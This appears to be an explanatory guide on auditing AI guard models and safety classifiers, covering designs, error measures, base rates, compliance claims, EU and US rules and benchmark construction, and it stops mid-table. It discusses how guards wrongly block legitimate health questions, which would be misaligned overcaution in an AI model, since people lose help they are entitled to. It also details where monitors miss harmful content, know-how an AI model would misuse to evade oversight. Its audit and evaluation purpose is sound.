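# Auditing guard models and content-safety classifiers for language models

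## What guard models do and how their errors are counted

A guard model is a classifier that reads the messages going into or coming out of a language model and labels each one safe or unsafe under a set of written rules, called the policy. Most guard models are themselves language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. The term "content-safety classifier" also covers smaller models that return a number instead of generating text. Operators put these classifiers around a chatbot because training the chatbot to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own. An audit measures whether a guard performs as claimed, for example whether it catches nine in ten requests for help with fraud, or whether it rarely blocks nurses' questions about overdoses.

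### The path from message to action

A guard can run before the main model, after it, or both. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them. Its report, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, gives the case for each position. An input guard that blocks a prompt saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt, but the product may have to hold the reply back during the check.

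*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, illustrates the process with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from the zoo. Software first inserts the conversation into a template, which also contains a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the required answer format. One forward pass, a single run of the network over this text, then gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Meta trained Llama Guard to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a score.

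The operator's software flags the message if the score is above a threshold, and the resulting label is the verdict. In the tiger example, Llama Guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, and a second line of output names the category, criminal planning. A new threshold or a reworded policy can change such verdicts even if the model stays the same.

The surrounding product determines what happens next. It may refuse the request, withhold the reply, pass the message to a human reviewer or a more expensive model, or just keep a record. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that can also explain which rule a reply broke, so that the chatbot can try again.

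### Kinds of guard, 2017 to 2026

Perspective API, the best-known early content-safety classifier, predates present-day chatbots. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scored online comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that is a small encoder classifier with about 102 million parameters. An encoder converts the whole text into a list of numbers, and a final layer, the head, turns those numbers into scores. This design is fast and needs little compute, but operators cannot give it a policy. Its rules are whatever the human labellers applied to the training comments, and the operator can adjust only the threshold.

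Researchers came to use Perspective to measure toxicity in language models' output, but two problems with it should warn auditors. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of toxicity in ordinary traffic. It also retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text snippets, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Researchers will not be able to repeat such a check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

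*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, which handled traffic to a language model. It was a small GPT model with its text-producing layer replaced by eight heads, one for each category of harm or severe subcategory. OpenAI trained it partly on its own traffic after finding that models trained on public data sets performed poorly on that traffic. Like Perspective, it returned scores under a policy its maker had fixed.

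Llama Guard, released in December 2023, moved the list of harm categories into the model's input. Inan and colleagues objected that existing moderation services applied one fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on part of a collection of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. To train the model to follow the list, they removed the violated category from some training templates and changed the label on those examples to "safe". All the training labels still came from one set of six harm categories. Operators who run Llama Guard with its built-in list in effect have a fixed-taxonomy guard, which applies its maker's categories instead of the operator's own rules.

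Each of these classifiers did best against the others on its own developer's data. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's model beat Perspective on data labelled under OpenAI's categories, but Perspective did better on Jigsaw's data. Llama Guard beat both by a wide margin on Meta's test set, while OpenAI's model kept a slight lead on OpenAI's test set unless the Llama Guard template included worked examples. A published score therefore depends partly on how closely the test's labels resemble those the guard was trained on.

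Alibaba's Qwen Team continued the fixed-taxonomy design on a larger scale with Qwen3Guard, which it trained on more than 1.19 million examples under nine categories (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The model has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. To find such cases, the team trained pairs of models, one biased toward flagging content and one toward passing it, and applied the label where they disagreed. Operators can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A streaming version scores a reply token by token as the main model produces it, so it does not have to wait for the complete answer.

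No list of general harms covers everything a business may need to forbid. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. A policy-conditioned guard receives the operator's own rules with each message and is meant to apply them. DynaGuard is one such guard, and its makers trained it on simulated conversations paired with thousands of policies. They also tested Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's original, on 543 handcrafted conversations with custom rules written into its template. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure explained below) of only 13.1%, so a guard may not apply custom rules even if its template has a place for them.

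Some guards generate reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models, of roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason from a supplied policy at low, medium or high effort. The reasoning gives a reviewer something to read, but it takes time, and the gain in accuracy may be small. DynaGuard runs with or without reasoning, and Hoover and colleagues measured a difference of 1.3 percentage points in F1 between the two. Labelled data also remains useful, since OpenAI acknowledges, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

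A probe is a small classifier that works without a separate language model. Its input is the main model's activations, the internal numbers that the main model already computes while processing a prompt. The simplest version, used as a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, averages the results over all tokens, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Averaging can make the probe miss a short harmful passage in a long document, so the Google DeepMind team also built probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

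On requests for help with cyberattacks, the team's best probes roughly matched classifiers made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also tried a cascade in which the probe passes messages that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and leaves the rest to Flash. With Flash handling 8% of the messages, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash did alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes into production in Gemini. An outside auditor cannot run a probe without access to the main model's internals.

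All these designs remain in use, and they overlap, since a guard may reason about a fixed list as well as a supplied policy. In its comparison of guards, Artificial Analysis ran Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4 and OpenAI's moderation service without adding policy text, and wrote its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

### The confusion matrix and its measures

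Each of these guards can make two kinds of error. It can pass a message that breaks the policy or flag one that does not. A confusion matrix counts both kinds of error by comparing the guard's verdicts with the correct labels. The matrix below shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with controversial items counted as unsafe. It comes from *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts. Each cell is a percentage of all texts.

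| | Guard flags the text | Guard passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Label: unsafe | 46.0 (true positives) | 8.8 (false negatives) |
| Label: safe | 20.9 (false positives) | 24.4 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of violating items that the guard flags, 46.0 / (46.0 + 8.8), or 84%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, 20.9 / (20.9 + 24.4), or 46%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, 46.0 / (46.0 + 20.9), or 69%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.76. It is low if either precision or recall is low, and it does not count true negatives.

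These figures count items the guard labels controversial as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted them as safe, recall fell to 47% and precision rose to 89%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. The same model would then have ranked tenth in recall among the 14 guards instead of first.

AUROC does not depend on a single threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a guard flag more of everything, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise. A plot of one against the other at every threshold is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating item scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A single confusion matrix gives only one point on the curve. If the guard returns only a yes or a no, the area under the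 straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, which is 0.69 for the matrix above. A guard with a high AUROC may still perform badly in use if the operator has chosen the wrong threshold.

The arithmetic is also an easy way to check published results. For Llama Guard, Harsh and colleagues report a precision of 78.5% in their results table, but their confusion matrix gives 60%. The Qwen3Guard figures are consistent with each other, but interpreting them requires knowing how the texts were labeled. About 85% of the texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, and the benchmark labels those unsafe if their Perspective score is above 0.5. Many of the "false positives" may therefore be disagreements with Perspective, and the 46% rate is a poor guide to how often the guard would block ordinary users.

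### Rare violations and low precision

Unsafe texts make up 54.7% of that benchmark but are much rarer in live traffic. Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of randomly sampled items from OpenAI's traffic received any undesired label, and that self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. The share of violating messages, called the base rate, strongly affects precision even when the guard's behaviour on each kind of message stays the same.

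Suppose that 1,000,000 messages arrive and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, violate the policy. A guard with 90% recall flags 900 of these and misses 100. With a false-positive rate of only 1%, it still wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable messages. Of the 10,890 messages flagged in all, 900 are violations, so the guard's precision is about 8%.

Precision is πR / (πR + (1 − π)F), where π is the base rate, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. In the next table, R is 90%, F is 1%, and only the base rate varies.

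| Base rate | Violations flagged per million messages | Acceptable messages flagged per million | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 3.4% | 30,600 | 9,660 | 76.0% | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.04% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% | 0.07 |

A vendor who tests on a balanced set can thus report an F1 of 0.94 for a guard whose F1 in service is 0.15, and both figures are correct. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC do not depend on the base rate, although they will change if the live messages are harder or easier than the test messages. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because the guard in the example is right 99.0% of the time, while a guard that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues gave up plain agreement rates for checking their own labellers because the many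 harmless examples could similarly push the figure arbitrarily high.

At a base rate of 0.1% and recall of 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. Whether an operator needs a rate that low depends on what happens to flagged messages. At the 1% rate, human reviewers would read about twelve flagged messages for every violation they find, which may be tolerable if the harm is grave. A product that refuses flagged messages automatically would turn away 9,990 acceptable requests per million messages to stop 900 bad ones.

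## Turning a claim of compliance into a testable statement

Suppose, as a running example, that a vendor offers a guard to a company that runs a health-information chatbot. The vendor claims at least 95% recall on self-harm instructions and at most 1% false positives on ordinary health questions. Nobody can test these claims because the vendor has not said which messages they cover, whose definition of self-harm instructions they use, or which settings the guard runs with.

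### Three different claims

A vendor that says its guard is "95% effective" may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence. A benchmark claim is that the guard reached the stated figures on a particular set of labelled texts. A policy claim is that the guard applies a particular written policy to the messages the policy covers. A deployment claim is that a chatbot using the guard keeps harmful replies below a stated rate.

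A benchmark claim is the easiest to check. An auditor can rerun the test if they have the name and version of the test set, the guard's settings and the scoring method. They should also ask whether the vendor trained the guard on those texts or on others from the same source. Even a confirmed score depends on the rules used to label the set, as with the Perspective-based labels in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. For example, a public set's "self-harm" category may include many messages from people who say they feel suicidal, which a health chatbot should answer rather than block.

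Testing a policy claim requires messages that people have labelled under that policy, with enough violating and acceptable ones to estimate both error rates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model card for the larger of its two policy-conditioned guards, makes such a claim with the words "Bring your own policy". Good scores under one policy do not establish that the guard follows whatever policy it is given, because it may have learned a similar rule in training and may be ignoring the text it receives. The auditor has to change the rule and check whether the verdicts change accordingly, as a later section explains.

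A deployment claim concerns the whole product, so whether it holds depends on more than the guard's recall. Let π be the share of prompts that ask for self-harm instructions, R the guard's recall on them, and c the share of missed requests that the chatbot answers with instructions. If nothing checks the replies, π × (1 − R) × c of all prompts receive a harmful reply.

If π is 0.04%, the share of sampled user prompts in which Markov and colleagues found self-harm content of any kind, then a million prompts contain 400 such requests. A guard with 95% recall misses 20 of them, and a chatbot that answers half of the requests it receives gives 10 harmful replies. A guard with 80% recall misses 80, but if the chatbot behind it answers only one in twenty, it gives 4 harmful replies, so the product with the weaker guard is safer by this measure.

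To estimate c, the auditor has to run the guard and the chatbot together rather than test the chatbot alone on typical requests, because wording that causes the guard to fail may also cause the chatbot to fail. After launch, reviewers also need a random sample of messages that includes those the guard passed, because reviewing only flagged messages will never reveal a miss.

### What a testable claim has to fix

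The vendor's sentence in the example is best read as a policy claim. The table shows what the sentence leaves unspecified and one way to complete it. Other choices would be just as legitimate, as long as both sides agree on them before the test.

| Part of the claim | What the vendor has left open | A version that an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and version | What counts as self-harm instructions | The operator's self-harm policy, version 3, attached in full. It forbids requests for methods and permits requests for support |
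| Unit judged | Prompt, reply or conversation | The user's latest prompt, without earlier turns |
| Languages and users | Who is writing, and in what language | Adults who write to this chatbot in English or Spanish |
| Guard version | Which release, with which settings | Release 2.1, with the vendor's template and reasoning switched off |
| Threshold | The score at which the guard flags a prompt | 0.5 |
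| Tolerated error rates | The groups of messages behind the two percentages | At most 5% of violating prompts missed, and at most 1% of ordinary health questions flagged, in each language |
| Pass rule | What result would count as failure | The guard passes only if both limits hold after an allowance for sampling error |

The policy needs a version number because rules change after people have labelled data under them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes testing the guard on a data set the company had released with its 2022 moderation paper. OpenAI used its current internal policies for the test and had to adapt one of them to account for changes since the data set's release. Without such an adjustment, a guard that applies the new rule correctly is marked wrong wherever the old labels differ.

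The choice of unit can greatly change a figure. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of ordinary questions, and its errors are independent, a conversation with twenty such questions has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one wrongful flag. A vendor could therefore report 1% per prompt or 18% per conversation for the same guard. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a patient who keeps asking about the same medicine may be wrongly flagged each time. The per-conversation rate therefore has to be measured separately.

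A compliance claim also needs separate evidence for each language it covers. OpenAI reports results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages on MMMLU, a translated general-knowledge exam. At high reasoning effort, the larger model scores 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. The model was tested in a chat setting, and OpenAI cautions that the scores do not directly assess classification under a supplied policy. An operator with Yoruba-speaking users might see the low score as a reason to test the guard in Yoruba, but could not use it to estimate the guard's recall.

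"Guard version" has to include the settings, since the same weights can behave differently under different settings. OpenAI gives the exam results at three levels of reasoning effort but does not state which level it used for its classification scores. OpenAI also warns in the model card that the guard will not work correctly outside its own message format, so an auditor who formats the input wrongly may fail a sound guard. The version should also specify the threshold and any choice of mode, such as Qwen3Guard's strict or loose mode.

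A tolerated error rate means little until the parties define which messages it covers. "Ordinary health questions" could mean questions about colds and sunburn, on which almost any guard will meet a 1% limit. It could also include questions about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, which are much more like the forbidden requests. The operator should define the category from the questions its users ask, and set a separate limit for the difficult ones if it cares about them.

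The pass rule has to be set before the results are known, because almost every part of the claim can be adjusted afterwards. A vendor that has seen the errors can move the threshold, discard awkward items as mislabelled, or report only the language in which the guard scored better. Some of these changes may be justified, and an auditor can accept them if the report records each one and gives the result without it. The rule must also allow for chance, because a guard may exceed 95% on a small test and fall below it on a larger one. A later section calculates how many test cases the example needs.

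### How the choice of measure changes the result

OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard shows how much a reported score depends on the scoring rule. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the guard several policies at once and had it classify each text under all of them. A text counted as correct only if the guard's labels matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% on this measure, which OpenAI calls multi-policy accuracy.

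A text counts as a failure even if the guard gets nine policies right and only one wrong, so this result does not mean that 53.7% of the guard's individual labels were wrong. If a guard is right with probability p under each of k policies, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right with probability pᵏ. Such a guard, if right 90% of the time under each policy, would get 59% of texts entirely right with five policies and 35% with ten.

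OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so nobody can convert the multi-policy score of 46.3% into an accuracy per policy. If errors were independent, that score would imply about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and about 93% with ten. If the errors cluster on the same difficult texts, average accuracy per policy could be much lower for the same score. At the extreme, a guard that gets every label wrong whenever it gets one wrong would have an accuracy of 46.3% under each policy.

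The same report contains two tests without the all-or-nothing rule. One uses the 2022 moderation set. The other uses ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to an open-source chatbot, for which OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on some of its internal policies. The following table shows the F1 scores that OpenAI reports for both tests, in per cent. Safety Reasoner is a guard that OpenAI uses internally, gpt-5-thinking is a general reasoning model, and the last two rows show the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the guards.

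| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on the 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the larger guard with either 46.3% or 82.9%. The texts, the policies and the measure all differ between the two figures, so the gap should not be attributed to the scoring rule alone. Comparisons between models also depend on the test. The larger guard is 3.1 points ahead of gpt-5-thinking on multi-policy accuracy and 1.7 points behind it on ToxicChat. It leads the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from by 13.8 points on the internal test, but by only about 2.5 on each of the public ones. The published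 figures do not show whether the extra training helped most with applying several policies at once or the internal texts simply resemble the training data more closely.

None of these scores would support the vendor's claim in the running example. An F1 of 82.9% can result from 95% recall and 74% precision, or the reverse, and it isn't specific to self-harm. Another table in the report shows how often the larger guard, used as a chatbot, avoided an unsafe reply. It scored 1.000 for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, but 0.831 for self-harm instructions on a harder set of conversations. Neither figure is the guard's recall, and both describe a use that OpenAI advises against.

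### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to legally requiring providers to publish error rates. It covers intermediary services, including hosting services and social networks. Article 15, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires providers to report at least once a year on any content moderation they carried out. If they use automated moderation, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to the copy of the article in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

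Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, object that literal accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, and that the Act does not specify the data set or the standard of correctness. They argue for interpreting "accuracy" as precision and recall.

Whether Article 15 applies to a chatbot depends on the Act's definitions, which do not mention chatbots. The Act covers services that transmit, cache or host information "provided by" a user, and defines content moderation as action against illegal or forbidden content that users provide. A prompt fits that description better than a reply, which the company's own model generates. On this reading, a guard that checks replies in a stand-alone chatbot probably falls outside the reporting duty, and a guard that checks prompts falls within it only if the service counts as an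 intermediary. A chatbot that searches the web might also count as an online search engine, which the Act defines as a service that takes queries and searches, in principle, all websites.

Article 37 also requires independent audits at least once a year, but only for online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits, and its preamble discusses how auditors should check whether a company has reduced the risks of applications built on large language models, "such as chat functionalities". A chatbot inside a designated social network can therefore be audited even if the same chatbot on its own website would not be.

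These audit rules contain many of the parts of a testable claim. Before auditors begin, they must set their criteria and a materiality threshold, which is the size of error that would affect their conclusions. Their report must describe any later change of method. They choose the sample without interference from the company and must justify its size. For algorithmic systems, the preamble recommends tests, including independently reproducing the company's accuracy figures. The auditors reach a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, with high but not absolute assurance.

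The company largely sets the standard it is audited against, because auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets those benchmarks but the auditors consider them inadequate, the European Commission provides for a verdict of "positive with comments". A platform whose benchmark allows low recall could in principle receive that verdict without improving its recall, so a reader has to check the benchmark as well as the verdict.

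### Voluntary guidance and the White House accord

In Britain the guidance is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates model capabilities and developers' safeguards. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step assessment plan in five principles and includes a template for developers to fill in. To help developers turn test results into decisions, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

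AISI defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. A guard is only one such measure, so AISI's guidance is most useful for claims about a deployment, where the guard's recall is one piece of evidence. The definition covers only harm that gets through, so an operator who also worries about blocking health questions would have to add a limit on false positives.

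US President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They could well include a classifier that blocks requests for help with pathogens, but a self-harm guard fits less obviously. The commitments Mascellino lists don't include an error rate.

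The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no means of enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is an agreed standard to test against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

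The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define an auditor's qualifications or independence and has no rule for conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Even so, without them an evaluator might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. The EU rules are stricter here. The European Commission tells platforms to pay particular attention to other services an auditor has sold them, such as one-off tests of content moderation systems.

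A vendor that only supplies a guard to a chatbot's operator would probably fall outside all of these arrangements. It is unlikely to count as an intermediary under the Digital Services Act, it has not signed the accord, and AISI's guidance is not binding. The operator's best way to get the evidence is therefore through the contract, which can specify the policy, the test conditions and the pass rule, and require a new test whenever the vendor changes the guard.

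## Building the test set and its labels

To check the health chatbot's guard, an auditor needs prompts that break the operator's self-harm policy, ordinary health questions that do not, and a correct label for each. How the auditor collects these can change the same guard's scores by tens of percentage points.

### Choosing the texts

Public test sets are the easiest test data to obtain, and many guards already have published scores on them. But the labels in each set follow somebody else's rules. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), which tests a guard on eight public benchmarks, describes one of them, Aegis, as about 11,000 hand-labelled examples that follow NVIDIA's list of harms. The chatbot's operator could reuse such texts but would have to relabel them under its own policy.

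The stated size of a test set also needs checking. The same paper lists 5,000 labelled examples for WildGuardTest, from the Allen Institute for AI, while Artificial Analysis counts about 1,725 items. Each item can have three labels, for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal, so 5,000 is probably the number of labels. Three labels on one exchange provide less information than labels on three different exchanges.

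An auditor who wants new texts can sample real traffic or generate them. A random sample of live prompts shows how the chatbot's users write, so it is the best source of ordinary health questions, but it contains few violations. If 0.04% of prompts concern self-harm, as Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic, the auditor would have to read 250,000 prompts to find about 100 that do. Searching the logs for words such as "suicide", or for prompts that a guard has already flagged, is much faster, but it leaves out violations with unusual wording. Guards are probably more likely to miss those violations, so recall measured on such a sample will tend to be too high.

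Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, generated their texts from written policies. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents, including social networks' rules, guidance from bar associations and the EU's data protection law. The team used GPT-4o to help condense these into over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote statements, requests and conversations that break a given rule. The set has more than 100,000 items in eight domains.

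This method can supply violations of a rule that real users rarely break. However, the initial label only records what the generator was asked to write. The generator may write something harmless or break a different rule, so people need to read at least a sample. Generated messages may also share phrasing that distinguishes them from real ones. If all the violations are generated and all the acceptable prompts come from traffic, a guard could separate the two by style alone.

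Pairing reduces this risk. For each violating message, Kang and colleagues had a model write one on the same topic that complies with the rule. In the health example, the safe message might come from a parent who asks how many tablets are dangerous because their child has swallowed some, and the violating message might ask the same question with the stated aim of self-harm. A guard that reacts only to the topic will label both messages the same way and get one wrong.

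XSTest, a public, handwritten set, uses a similar contrast. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 250 safe prompts containing words common in harmful requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. Close pairs are harder than most live messages, so the auditor should test the vendor's 1% limit on the random sample of real questions instead.

### Choosing who labels

Labellers should work from the operator's written policy, without seeing the guard's verdicts. Questions about doses may require a labeller with clinical knowledge. At least two people should label each item independently, because even careful labellers disagree about some messages.

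A model can label far more text than people can, but its mistakes become errors in the test labels. These errors raise the scores of guards that make the same mistakes and lower the scores of guards that avoid them. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, discussed below, has this problem because most of its labels come from Perspective scores.

### Holding items back

The vendor may need some labelled examples to set the threshold and check the template, so the auditor can provide a development set and keep the test set private. Both members of a pair should go into the same set, as should all messages written from the same template. Otherwise the vendor will in effect have seen part of the test set.

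Once a test set is public, an auditor cannot hold it back from guard developers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists the training data of the guards it tests and shows that WildGuard's developers trained it on WildGuardTrain, the companion of WildGuardTest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guards perform much worse on prompts that do not derive from public benchmarks, and suggests overlap with training data as a possible cause. A later section examines that evidence.

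Some evaluators therefore keep their items secret. The security company Gray Swan publishes models' results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but withholds the benchmark items to keep them out of training data. Outsiders then cannot check whether the labels are right. An auditor can publish the policy, the labelling instructions and a few examples, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest. The items also become less useful each time the vendor learns which ones its guard got wrong, so a repeat audit needs some new ones.

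### A worked case: 14 guards on 79,331 texts

Harsh and colleagues reused four public datasets, keeping only texts about eight kinds of harm. They defined these harms within the "safety" heading of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The filter removed material on subjects such as cybercrime, fraud and privacy.

| Source | Texts kept | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Basis of the label |
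|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 31,583 | 35,938 | Perspective score above or below 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 11,553 | 0 | Human labellers |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 154 | 0 | Every item counts as unsafe |
| HarmBench | 103 | 103 | 0 | Every item counts as unsafe |

Recall ranges from 84% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to 16% for MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier. The recall of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is 25%. Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. They conclude that many widely deployed guards are dangerously conservative. The table below shows recall by category, in per cent, for five of the 14 guards and the average for all 14. EthicalEye is a small toxicity classifier.

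| Category | Average of 14 | Qwen3Guard 4B | EthicalEye | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | MetaHateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78 | 97.7 | 41.6 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 4.6 |
| Violence | 71 | 98.0 | 18.6 | 80.7 | 36.5 | 3.6 |
| Hate speech | 62 | 89.2 | 48.3 | 32.8 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Sexual content | 59 | 89.1 | 77.5 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 11.2 |
| Health misinformation | 57 | 82.2 | 21.5 | 57.4 | 22.0 | 5.6 |
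| Harassment | 54 | 77.8 | 89.5 | 18.6 | 22.9 | 29.0 |
| Profanity | 51 | 76.3 | 92.3 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 20.6 |
| Threats | 43 | 72.6 | 44.2 | 20.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |

On these figures, guards recognise self-harm well and threats badly, but the categories also have different label sources. All 173 self-harm texts are from BeaverTails, where people did the labelling. Profanity and threat texts come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, so Perspective labelled most of them. The low recall on threats may therefore be partly due to the guards and Perspective using different criteria for a threat.

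The category sizes are also unclear. The paper presents its eight category counts as a breakdown of the 43,393 unsafe texts, but they add up to 78,380. The counts probably include safe texts, in which case readers cannot tell how many unsafe texts most of the percentages are based on.

### What the labels can support

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe texts, so overall recall mostly measures agreement with Perspective. EthicalEye, which scores toxicity as Perspective does, has 71% recall on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 67% for WildGuard. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, EthicalEye's recall is 7% and WildGuard's is 100%. A health chatbot's operator who chose between them by recall on RealToxicityPrompts would pick EthicalEye, which misses nearly all requests like those in HarmBench.

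Some labels may even depend on text the guards did not see. Each item in RealToxicityPrompts has a prompt and a continuation. For each of seven kinds of toxicity, Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the two parts, and they labelled the item unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. But they list as a limitation that they evaluated "only prompts, not responses". If the guards read only the prompt, a guard that passed a mild prompt scoring 0.3 would be marked wrong whenever the continuation scored 0.9, because the average of 0.6 makes the item unsafe.

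All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts as well, which Harsh and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. The benchmark therefore measures false positives only on snippets that Perspective scored at 0.5 or less. The other three sources contain only unsafe texts, so any guard that flags at least one text there has a precision of 100%, and one that flags everything also has perfect recall.

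Some of the scores mean little, because a program could beat them without judging whether a text is safe. A program that flagged every text from the three all-unsafe sources and passed everything else would have 27% recall and 100% precision, compared with 25% and 81% for gpt-oss-safeguard. A program that flagged everything would come first in recall, and its F1 of 0.71 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 guards.

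The cutoff of 0.5 also affects the results. Harsh and colleagues repeated the scoring with cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7, which changes the reference labels but not the guards' verdicts. All figures below are percentages.

| Perspective cut | Texts labelled unsafe | Qwen3Guard recall | Qwen3Guard precision | gpt-oss-safeguard recall | gpt-oss-safeguard precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6 | 71.2 | 96.5 | 18.3 | 98.5 |
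| 0.4 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 89.9 | 20.3 | 95.6 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 84.0 | 68.8 | 24.9 | 80.7 |
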